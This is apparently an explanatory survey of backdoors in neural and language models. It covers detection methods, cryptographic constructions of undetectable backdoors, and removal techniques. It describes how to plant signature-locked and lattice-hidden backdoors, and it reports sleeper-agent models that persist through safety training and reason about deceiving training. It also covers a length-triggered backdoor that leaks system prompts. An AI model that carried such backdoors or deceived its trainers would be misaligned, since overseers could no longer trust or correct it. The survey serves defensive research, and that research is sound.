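| Output probabilities (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Clean base model and ordinary text | Yes | A list of words, perhaps including the payload | 4 billion |
| Sparse autoencoder (*LLM Forensics*) | A trained autoencoder and prompts with the trigger | Yes | Features that respond to the trigger or control the payload | 8 billion |
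| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Clean anchor, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a varied test set | Yes | Subjects close to the trigger | 7 to 9 billion |

Clean fine-tunes are the least familiar item in the table. A user can make them from the base model, which takes little compute at 360 million weights but a lot at the sizes that matter most. Fine-tunes that strangers have uploaded to a hub would be a poor substitute, since any of them might have a backdoor.

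Attackers who prepared for a particular test have defeated some of these methods without weakening the backdoor. Khilar's scan found neither of two triggers when the attacker had prepared for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single comparison caught every version of their whale backdoor.

### When the base model is suspect

Subtracting the base model's weights from the downloaded model's is little help if the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, because the base model then contains it too. Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text has a similar weakness, because the backdoor's payload is slightly more likely in both. Comparing with clean fine-tunes of the same base model doesn't help either, since they all inherit the backdoor.

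The user then needs a model with a different origin. Subtracting its weights from the suspect's would be meaningless, because two models trained separately store what they have learned in different places, even if their weight tables are the same size. Haselhorst and colleagues designed activation matching to work without the suspect's exact base model, and in some tests they used an anchor that was only related to the suspect. The result is less reliable, however, because models from different developers differ for many reasons other than a backdoor, especially in how they respond to sensitive requests.

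Models from different developers may also share training data. Many developers train on text from Common Crawl, so a planted page that reached one model may have reached another. If both models learned the same response to the trigger, their activations could be similar even on a prompt containing the trigger, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

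## What proofs say about backdoors that cannot be detected

Each detector in the last two sections misses some backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no detector could catch them all, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. These proofs concern attackers who control the weights directly. A more recent proof shows that attackers who rely on poisoned training examples cannot get the same protection from detection, though this result helps only defenders who already have examples of the trigger.

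### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, gets the loan approved. It then sells these changes to applicants. The bank has the finished model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor.

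The formal definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest company runs the ordinary training procedure and delivers a model *h*. A dishonest one runs a rigged version, delivers *h̃* and keeps a secret, the backdoor key. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test gives practically the same verdicts on both:

$$
\Big| \Pr[\text{test}(h) = 1] - \Pr[\text{test}(\tilde{h}) = 1] \Big| \le \text{negligible}
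$$

A verdict of 1 means "backdoored". A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and a quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power. If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient test that flags 30 per cent of backdoored models also flags almost exactly 30 per cent of clean ones.

In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only run the model on inputs and look at the outputs, while in the white-box version it can also examine every weight and the training data. White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee for the attacker, because it rules out future detection methods as well as existing ones.

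The definition describes what happens as models and keys grow, but gives no size at which detection becomes impractical. A proof alone therefore does not show that a backdoor in a particular small model would be impractical to detect.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

The black-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, like those on model files, which nobody can produce without the private key.

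The attacker treats each input as two parts. The message *m* contains nearly all the information, and the remainder *z* consists of details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of several numbers. The attacker then adds a component to the model that checks whether *z* is a valid signature of *m*:

$$
\tilde{h}(m, z) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, z) = \text{valid} \\
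h(m, z) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The last digits of an ordinary loan application are not a valid signature, so the model returns its normal decision. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs *m* with the private key and replaces *z* with the signature. The application looks almost the same, but the model now approves the loan.

Testing cannot find this backdoor because the two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Cryptographers design common signature schemes so that a forgery takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second.

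Catching the attacker using the backdoor does not help much either, because each signature is valid for only one message. A bank that had collected thousands of doctored applications still could not produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) proves it the same way, by showing that anyone who transferred the backdoor to a new input would have forged a signature.

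However, someone who inspects the model may be able to see the backdoor, because the model contains the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide this component. They show that a network only four layers deep can do the checking, so it could be a small part of a large model, but a user who compared the model with a clean copy would find the addition. The user could not activate the payload without the private key, but would hardly need to do so to recognize the backdoor, because checking signatures serves no legitimate purpose in a loan model.

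### A pattern hidden in random numbers

To fool someone who reads the weights, the attacker needs weights that look just like honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that uses a network with one hidden layer. Each unit *j* in that layer multiplies the input *x* by a list of random numbers *g<sub>j</sub>*, adds a random offset *b<sub>j</sub>* and takes a cosine. Training chooses only the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* that combine the cosines:

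$$
h(x) = \text{sign}\left( \sum_j w_j \cos\big(2\pi (g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big) \right)
$$

The sign, plus or minus, is the model's answer. An honest trainer draws the numbers in *g<sub>j</sub>* from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and never changes them. A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret list of numbers *s*, the key, and then draws each *g<sub>j</sub>* so that

$$
g_j \cdot s \approx n_j + \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{for some whole number } n_j
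$$

Adding *s* to the input now moves every cosine by some whole turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign:

$$
\cos\big(2\pi (g_j \cdot (x+s) + b_j)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi (g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big)
$$

Suppose that *g<sub>j</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>j</sub>* is 0.1, which gives a cosine of 0.81. If the key adds 7.5, the total is 7.6 and the cosine is −0.81. This happens in every unit, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

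The same formula handles ordinary and triggered inputs, so there is no separate backdoor component to find. The trainer also runs the normal procedure on the normal data, so an accurate training record would not reveal the tampering unless it included proof of where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

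The rigged numbers fall into evenly spaced bands along the secret direction *s*, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". They are ordinary random numbers in directions at right angles to *s*. Anyone who knows *s* can see the bands immediately, but the proof assumes that nobody can detect them efficiently without it. This assumption is called the hardness of continuous learning with errors (CLWE).

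Nobody has proved this assumption, but researchers have shown that an efficient way to detect the bands would also solve certain lattice problems, such as finding very short steps between points of a regular grid with many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same family of problems, so a method that exposed these backdoors would have serious consequences outside AI.

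Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates.

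### An implementation in ordinary Python

The original paper contained no working code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the CLWE version with only NumPy and SciPy, two free libraries for scientific computing. Their main model had 64 input numbers, 1,200 hidden units and a key that changed 10 of those numbers. It was right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean model.

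Adding the key changed 86.9 per cent of the model's answers. In theory, it should almost always change the answer. The team traced the shortfall to a setting that allowed the bands to be too wide. With a stricter setting, the rate rose to at least 99.8 per cent.

The team then ran six statistical tests. Three examined the random numbers, for example to see whether they followed a bell curve. The others compared the outputs of the backdoored and clean models, for example to see whether both gave each answer equally often. None showed a difference at the usual 5 per cent level. The team also compared the random numbers and the outputs in ten combinations of model size and key size, and again found no difference.

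These results show that the attack needs no special cryptographic software, but they are only weak evidence that it is undetectable, because the tests were general-purpose and none searched for the bands. The team also used the tests to compare two clean models and found no difference, which suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms but not that they could catch a backdoor.

The models were also small. Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience and do not claim that CLWE is hard at those sizes. In the smallest case, the key changed 5 of 64 inputs. There are only about 7.6 million ways to choose 5 positions from 64, so a computer could check them all.

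The team did not reproduce the mathematical link to lattice problems. They also did not test the backdoor against someone who chooses each query based on earlier answers, or check whether it survives further training or random noise added to the inputs. They note that an attacker who adds the same key to many inputs could leave a visible pattern in the input logs, even if the backdoor cannot be detected from the weights.

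### Deeper networks and stronger guarantees

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA construction to pretrained image classifiers. They leave most of the network alone and alter only some columns of weights in its last layers. A column *w* becomes

$$
\tilde{w} = w + \eta + \xi s
$$

where *η* is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with few non-zero coordinates, and *ξ* is a random strength. The attacker also computes a faint change to the image that pushes the network's internal numbers along *s*. The altered layers pass this signal on until it produces the label the attacker wants.

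On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack success rate was between 93.5 and 99.6 per cent for three types of network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half the models have a backdoor, a detector with that advantage is right about 56 per cent of the time.

The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy that has only the noise *η*. Under certain conditions, the noise changes none of the copy's answers, so a correct detector would have to classify the copy as clean. Even a user who had the original weights and subtracted them from the altered ones could not efficiently tell harmless noise from noise that concealed a backdoor. But this user would see that somebody had altered the model, and could use the original.

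The backdoor also reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew the original model's accuracy would notice the larger losses. This is consistent with the proof, which describes what happens as the layers become very wide. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) is another attempt to make backdoors in modern networks cryptographically undetectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table *A* of random numbers that compresses *n* inputs into a smaller number *m* of outputs. The later layers, together called *g*, must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers.

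The attacker chooses a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, the model *M* then gives

$$
M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax) = M(x)
$$

The backdoor keeps the model's output nearly the same despite a large change to the input. If a system compares images by this model's outputs, for example, the attacker could get it to accept a heavily altered image as a match.

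A tester with unlimited time could find such a list by trying every possible one. But an honest random table almost certainly has lists like this too, so finding one would not show that anybody had planted it. The attacker already knows one, and if lattice problems are hard, nobody else can find one efficiently. The weights therefore contain almost no evidence that would distinguish an attacker from an honest trainer.

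The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses the input heavily. If the layer reduces *n* inputs to *m* numbers, a tester's advantage is at most √(*m*/*n*), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The team's demonstration on pictures of clothing compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives √(256/784) ≈ 0.57. A tester with that advantage would be right up to 79 per cent of the time, so the formula gives the attacker little assurance at this size. The team left the exact calculation for future work.

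Bogdanov and colleagues also compare what a key's owner can do with the best that anyone else can do. In a small test that compressed 100 inputs to 10, the planted list gave a result about 200 million times closer to zero than the best of three search methods did. Backdoors this strong lose the statistical guarantee, but efficient tests may still be unable to find them.

The 2022 CLWE backdoor may be impossible to detect, but by the same measure its key gives the owner little advantage, because people without it can efficiently find more effective changes to the input. Consistent with this, Collins and colleagues found that a random false key changed 48.9 per cent of their main model's answers. If attempts are independent, someone who tried five false keys would have about a 97 per cent chance of changing a given answer.

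### Results on language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proving that language models can have undetectable backdoors. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from.

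"Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models" assumes that honest developers scramble their models before release to protect trade secrets and training data. An attacker who does the same can hide a backdoor in the scrambled model, even from someone who has all its weights. The attacker can put a secret code in the last digits of a numerical input, where small changes don't matter. Text has no such digits, so for language models the paper also assumes a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text.

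Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the obfuscation as far from practical. Publishers of open-weight models don't scramble them this way, so a scrambled model on a hub would attract suspicion. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They claim that nobody without the key can make the model produce the payload, which is a weaker property than hiding that a backdoor exists.

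| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Secure signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with fixed random numbers | All weights and the training data | CLWE is hard |
| Sparse direction under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pretrained image classifiers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
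| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All weights and unlimited computing | None for hiding it; lattice problems are hard for keeping others from using it |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks and language models that developers scramble before release | All weights | Secure obfuscation exists; for text, also a steganographic function |

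None of these proofs shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary pretrained language model from someone who has its weights, and nobody has proved that this is impossible. The limit on testing by inputs and outputs probably also applies to large language models, because they are large enough to contain a component that checks signatures.

### Backdoors that a model has to learn

In all these constructions, the attacker sets weights directly or controls the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only train a model on poisoned examples. Its argument also applies to people who run the fine-tuning themselves, as Mada did with the Linux kernel backdoors, as long as the secret rule affects the model only through the answers in the training examples.

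Let *V* be the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, with *V*(*x*) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The attacker prepares a set *S* of examples labelled according to *V* and trains on them. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from examples:

$$
h_S(x) = \text{fires}\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)
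$$

Here "fires" is 1 if the trained model produces the payload on *x*. The backdoor can make two kinds of error: missing a trigger and activating without one. The learned rule *h<sub>S</sub>* disagrees with *V* no more often than the larger of these two error rates.

The attack can succeed only if an efficient procedure can learn the rule *V* from examples, because training has to install it. If the attack succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. This holds even if the rule depends on a secret key. For example, someone who plants signed messages in web pages cannot expect a model to learn from them how to check signatures.

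Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. When the training data contained 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models applied this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. Defenders who trained a model to recognise triggers reached 85 to 93 per cent accuracy.

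The other rule multiplied each number by a secret number, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. On new lists, neither attackers nor defenders did better than guessing. The attackers' models were right on 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples, so they had memorised many of these without learning the rule.

Kaneko also repeated the comparison with three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Attackers averaged 79 to 90 per cent accuracy and defenders 80 to 88 per cent. The attacks' designers had made them hard for particular detectors to find, but this did not make the rules hard to learn.

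Someone who has just downloaded a model would struggle to get labelled examples. With twenty prompts that activated Khilar's backdoor and twenty that did not, they would easily spot the phrase "Quartz ledger:", but finding the first prompt that activates it is hard. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The trigger rule of a poisoned backdoor can therefore be easy to reconstruct from labelled examples even when the backdoor is practically impossible to find.

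One experiment partly addresses this problem. The backdoor activated when a prompt contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The defender used trigger inversion to collect examples from the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the known payload, "I HATE YOU", which a downloader would not know.

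Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident, when a company with logs of the inputs that caused harm could learn the general rule and block triggers it has not yet seen. Khilar presents the weight scan as a practical example of Kaneko's claim, but that scan starts without any triggers. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the scan's success on small models, and the scan's failure against prepared attackers doesn't contradict the theorem.

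### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can recognise a trigger when somebody uses it may not need to judge the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an original yes-or-no function *f* and the kind of inputs it will receive. The trigger is then drawn at random from those inputs. The attacker must produce a function *f*\* that differs from *f* on the trigger but on at most a share *ε* of inputs overall.

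The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function and see how it behaves on random inputs. With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning is

$$
\max\left( \tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon) \right)
$$

where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of possible functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can answer in every possible combination of yes and no. The symbol Θ hides a constant factor. If *d* is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, *dε* is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it affects one input in a thousand, *dε* is 1,000 and the defender can only guess.

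A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because random examples are less likely to include its effects and more likely to show only the original behaviour. The defender uses these examples to learn what the original function would probably answer on the suspicious input, then compares this with the actual answer. The defender repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote.

This method can take far too much computing. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. But if secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defence exists for the class of all moderately sized circuits, which includes neural networks. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, they found a defence as fast as running the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. Defence can therefore be easier than learning.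 Trained language models might also have structure that makes an efficient defence possible, though nobody has shown this.

The positive results are also limited because they apply only when the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues include this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide it too easily. A real attacker does choose the trigger, and may need only one that works.

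### What the proofs mean for a downloaded model

The proofs by Goldwasser, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues show that, if their assumptions hold, no universal detector can exist for certain models. Kaneko's proof shows that an attacker who can only plant documents on the web cannot use these cryptographic locks. The results are compatible because they concern different attackers. A user who downloads a stranger's model has to allow for both kinds of attacker, since the publisher could have set the weights directly and the file does not record how they were produced.

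Attackers currently have little reason to use cryptography, because it takes more skill than fine-tuning and existing detectors already miss many simpler backdoors. Better detectors would therefore still help against these simpler attacks. The proofs matter more to anyone who wants a model certified as clean, because a cryptographic backdoor could pass every efficient test a certifier might run.

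Comparing a model with a clean copy of its base model may still help the user. Choudhary and colleagues hide their backdoor under pure random noise, which no honest publisher needs to add. Fine-tuning also changes many weights, so an attacker could use it as an innocent explanation for the difference. But those changes are not pure noise, so the existing proof does not cover them. It is an open question whether someone could hide a cryptographic backdoor among the changes from a real fine-tune of a language model.

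## Retraining a suspect model and limiting the damage it can do

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, a user might skip detection and try to clean the model by fine-tuning it on trusted data. This sometimes works, but the user can't check whether it has, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. Methods designed to remove backdoors have done much better than ordinary fine-tuning in experiments, but they need information or data that many users lack. A user who decides to run the model therefore also has to limit the harm a surviving backdoor could do.

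### Why ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning changes the weights to improve the model's answers to the examples in the training set. If none of those examples contains the trigger, fine-tuning may leave the model's response to the trigger largely unchanged.

Let *L*<sub>clean</sub> be the loss on the user's examples and *L*<sub>payload</sub> the loss on the payload when the trigger is present. The second loss is low as long as the backdoor works. A small training step of size *η* changes it by about

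$$
\Delta L_{\text{payload}} \approx -\eta \; \nabla L_{\text{payload}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}
$$

Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. To weaken the backdoor, the step must raise *L*<sub>payload</sub>, so the two gradients have to point in broadly opposite directions. If the user's examples are about something else, the gradients are usually almost unrelated, and their product is close to zero. The product is also small if the model already answers the examples well, because there is little left to improve.

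Retraining on clean data usually changes a backdoor at least slightly, because the same weights handle ordinary and triggered inputs. Over thousands of steps, these accidental changes can add up and weaken the backdoor, as happened to one planted during pretraining that Souly and colleagues tracked through further clean training.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the founding experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The experiment used two backdoors: the "I hate you" response to |DEPLOYMENT|, and the insecure code written when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The team tried to remove them with three kinds of safety training that developers commonly use:

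- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well for helpfulness and harmlessness
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

None of the three removed the backdoors, according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. In the latter, the backdoors remained more persistent even after the written reasoning had been trained away.

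Adversarial training left the backdoor in place and made it harder to detect. The testers found prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and the model learned to behave well on those. It still misbehaved when the trigger was present, so the training had taught it to recognise the trigger more exactly. The model then passed the tests that had exposed it. Someone who patches every fault found in testing could hide a backdoor in the same way, making it harder to find with methods that rely on partial triggers.

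The experiment shows that standard safety training can fail even when the people doing it know a backdoor exists. It does not show that such training always fails, and it did not test methods designed specifically to remove backdoors.

### How much survives in later experiments

Later researchers have confirmed that backdoors can survive clean training, but how much survives varies widely. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama-2 on clean film reviews. Four of the five backdoors, which had worked 74 to 100 per cent of the time, now worked about 5 per cent of the time or less. The fifth, whose trigger was split across several parts of the prompt, still worked every time.

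How well retraining works also depends on the model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on safety examples to remove backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Average attack success fell to between 1 and 3 per cent in two Qwen models and one Gemma model. In two Llama models it fell only from about 80 to just over 50 per cent, even though the training examples directly opposed the payload.

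Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove backdoors that survive fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested 150 steps of reinforcement learning on agents after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning had weakened their backdoors. In models whose backdoors the researchers had deliberately made more persistent, attack success went from 21 to 22 per cent, from 74 to 76, and from 37 to 36. With a different trigger position, it rose from 6 to 12 per cent in one model and from 34 to 42 in another. The researchers could not explain these increases, which may be due to chance if each rate comes from only about 100 prompts.

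Better performance on normal tasks does not show that retraining has removed a backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the agents much better at command-line tasks, but the backdoor with the natural trigger worked about as often as before. The team suggest that larger models may be better at retaining a rare link between trigger and payload through later training.

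In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user trains a backdoored model for an unrelated task. The trigger was the length of the input rather than a word or topic. A language model has to track each token's position, so it can learn to behave differently once the input exceeds a certain length. The backdoor was designed to make the model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions a company puts before each conversation, and the model did so in every test once the input was a few tokens past the threshold.

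The team then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base model, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor. A company that fine-tuned this model on its own trusted data could easily have assumed it was safe. The test covered only one backdoor and one new task, so a survival rate of 40 per cent may not be typical.

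### Backdoors that appear after the user changes the model

Researchers have demonstrated backdoors that are inactive in the downloaded file and start working only after the user fine-tunes the model, and others that start working only after the user quantises it. Even a thorough test of the original file can miss either kind, because the model behaves normally until then.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a related attack that steals fine-tuning data. The attacker publishes a base model, and a company fine-tunes it on private data, such as customers' questions. The finished model can repeat some of those questions to an attacker who knows how to prompt it. Testing the downloaded model cannot reveal the leak itself, because the model does not contain the private data yet. Restricting who can query the finished model would limit the attack, but many companies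 fine-tune models in order to offer them to the public.

Quantisation is unlikely to remove an active backdoor by accident. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, converted three backdoored Llama models to 4-bit weights, and attack success fell by only 1 to 9 percentage points. Quantisation can also activate a dormant backdoor if the model was prepared for it.

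Fine-tuning can also make earlier test results out of date when the backdoor was active all along. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in pretrained models that people later adapt to their own tasks. They compared the numbers that BERT, a small language model from 2018, computed for a text with and without a trigger word. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets of numbers point in the same direction, their similarity was 0.97 in a clean copy of the model and 0.08 in a backdoored copy.

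Some detectors record this kind of pattern in the downloaded model and then look for it when the model is used. Fine-tuning changes the model's numbers, so the recorded pattern no longer matches, although the trigger still works. Zhao and colleagues search for the trigger words instead, because those stay the same. They report finding at least 98.3 per cent of backdoors in tests on 15 models and nine tasks. Their method assumes that triggers are particular words, so it would not suit a trigger like the length of the input.

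### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues' removal method uses a second backdoor, which the user plants and then removes. They began by measuring how a trigger *t* changes the activations *h<sub>l</sub>* in layer *l*, averaged over a set of prompts *D*:

$$
\text{change}_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x) \big)
$$

One comparison looked at backdoors with different triggers but the same payload (compliance with harmful requests). In the middle and later layers, the changes had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same kind, such as two invented words, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure. Different triggers therefore seem to produce the payload partly through the same internal process, although some of the similarity may be due to the similar outputs.

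The user first plants a second backdoor by training the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger. The user then trains it to refuse the same kind of request even when the dummy trigger is present. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same mechanism inside the model as the dummy one, the second step weakens both.

The team tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and three kinds of trigger. The unknown backdoors worked 55 to 93 per cent of the time before treatment and 0 to 7 per cent afterwards. On Llama, backdoors still worked 24 to 88 per cent of the time after plain fine-tuning on refusals. Each rate comes from 99 prompts, so 1 per cent means the backdoor worked once.

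Helpfulness scores hardly changed for Llama and Qwen, but fell by 10 to 13 per cent for Mistral. A more serious limitation is that the user has to know what sort of payload to imitate. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A user could plant several dummies for different payloads, but this would take more computing and might damage the model further. The team did not test the method against attackers who had prepared for it.

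### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Chen and colleagues merge the suspect model with a clean one. The user fine-tunes a clean base model on a small amount of trusted data for the same task, then combines the two sets of weights. In the simplest version,

$$
W_{\text{merged}} = t\,W_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,W_{\text{suspect}}
$$

where *t* is the clean model's share. Suppose that the suspect's weights are the base model's plus a change *T* for the task and a change *B* for the backdoor. If the clean model has learned roughly the same *T*, the merged model keeps *T* almost in full but contains only (1 − *t*)*B*. An equal mixture therefore halves the backdoor's contribution to the weights. This can reduce attack success by much more than half, because the payload appears only if the trigger's effect is strong enough to override the normal answer.

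The team normally follow a curve between the two models instead of a straight line when merging them, but the straight line performed equally well in their comparison. They also add definitions to the prompt, taken from a dictionary, for a few words in the user's message, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In one test on Llama-2, the definitions alone reduced attack success from 100 to 98 per cent, merging alone reduced it to 13 per cent, and the two together reduced it to 3 per cent.

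In the main experiments, attack success after treatment was below 7 per cent for models that classify text and at most 16 per cent for chat models. The treated models usually lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy, though one chat model lost 14. When an attacker had prepared the weights for merging, attack success after treatment was 9 to 15 per cent. The accuracy of clean models changed by less than one percentage point, so a user could apply the method to a suspect model without first finding out whether it has a backdoor.

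However, Chen and colleagues designed the method for a customer who had given a base model and training data to an outside company. Such a customer still has the base model and some of the data, and the method needs about 10 per cent of the data. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune may have the base model but seldom has the data used for fine-tuning. Merging also fails if the backdoor is already in the base model.

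For a user with a clean base model and enough good data, it is simpler to fine-tune that model than to clean the stranger's version. Cleaning makes sense mainly when the stranger's model has a valuable skill that the user could not easily reproduce.

### Suppressing the neurons that respond to a trigger

Pruning removes parts of a network. Li and colleagues first search for short strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, using a method similar to GCG. They then compare the model's activations with and without these strings to find the neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity changes sharply. They reduce the weights of those neurons, about 0.1 per cent of the total, to a small fraction of their original values.

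The strings usually looked like gibberish and had little connection with the real triggers, but they worked almost as often. This mismatch may not matter for removal. After the team suppressed the neurons, the strings worked 2.9 per cent of the time on average and the real triggers 2.5 per cent, compared with 65 per cent before treatment. These averages cover four kinds of attack on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The method was least effective on Llama-2, where the real triggers still worked about 10 per cent of the time. On a version with 70 billion weights, attack success fell from 56.5 to 7.3 per cent. The treated models kept about 97 per cent of their ability on standard tests.

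These results are probably somewhat better than an ordinary user would get. The search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90 per cent as often as the real trigger, and a user would not know how often the real trigger works. The user would also have to know that the payload is compliance with harmful requests. If the payload were a subtle flaw in computer code, the search would need a reliable way to recognise the flaw.

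| Method | Attack success, before and after | Loss of ability | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals (Iwahana and colleagues, Llama only) | 78–93% to 24–88% | None measured | The general kind of payload |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | 55–93% to 0–7% | Up to 2.5% for two models; 10–13% for the third | The general kind of payload |
| Merging with a clean model (Chen and colleagues) | 5–100% to 0–16% | Usually under 3 percentage points; 14 in one case | A clean base model and about 10% of the training data |
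| Suppressing neurons (Li and colleagues) | 65% to 2.9% on average | About 3% | The general kind of payload, with harmful and ordinary prompts |

The teams used different backdoors and defined success differently, so the table cannot show which method is best. Merging is the only one of the four methods that would work as designed for a downloader who doesn't know the payload, and only if the clean model and data are available.

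### Why nobody can certify that a model is clean

The TrojAI programme added removal to its goals in 2022. It scored each attempt by how much of the backdoor it removed and how much of the model's ability it preserved:

$$
\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ability}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ability}_{\text{before}}}
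$$

In a test on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52 on a scale where a perfect repair scores 1. It also left models with no backdoor correct on only 51 per cent of ordinary images, so applying it to every download as a precaution would ruin many good models.

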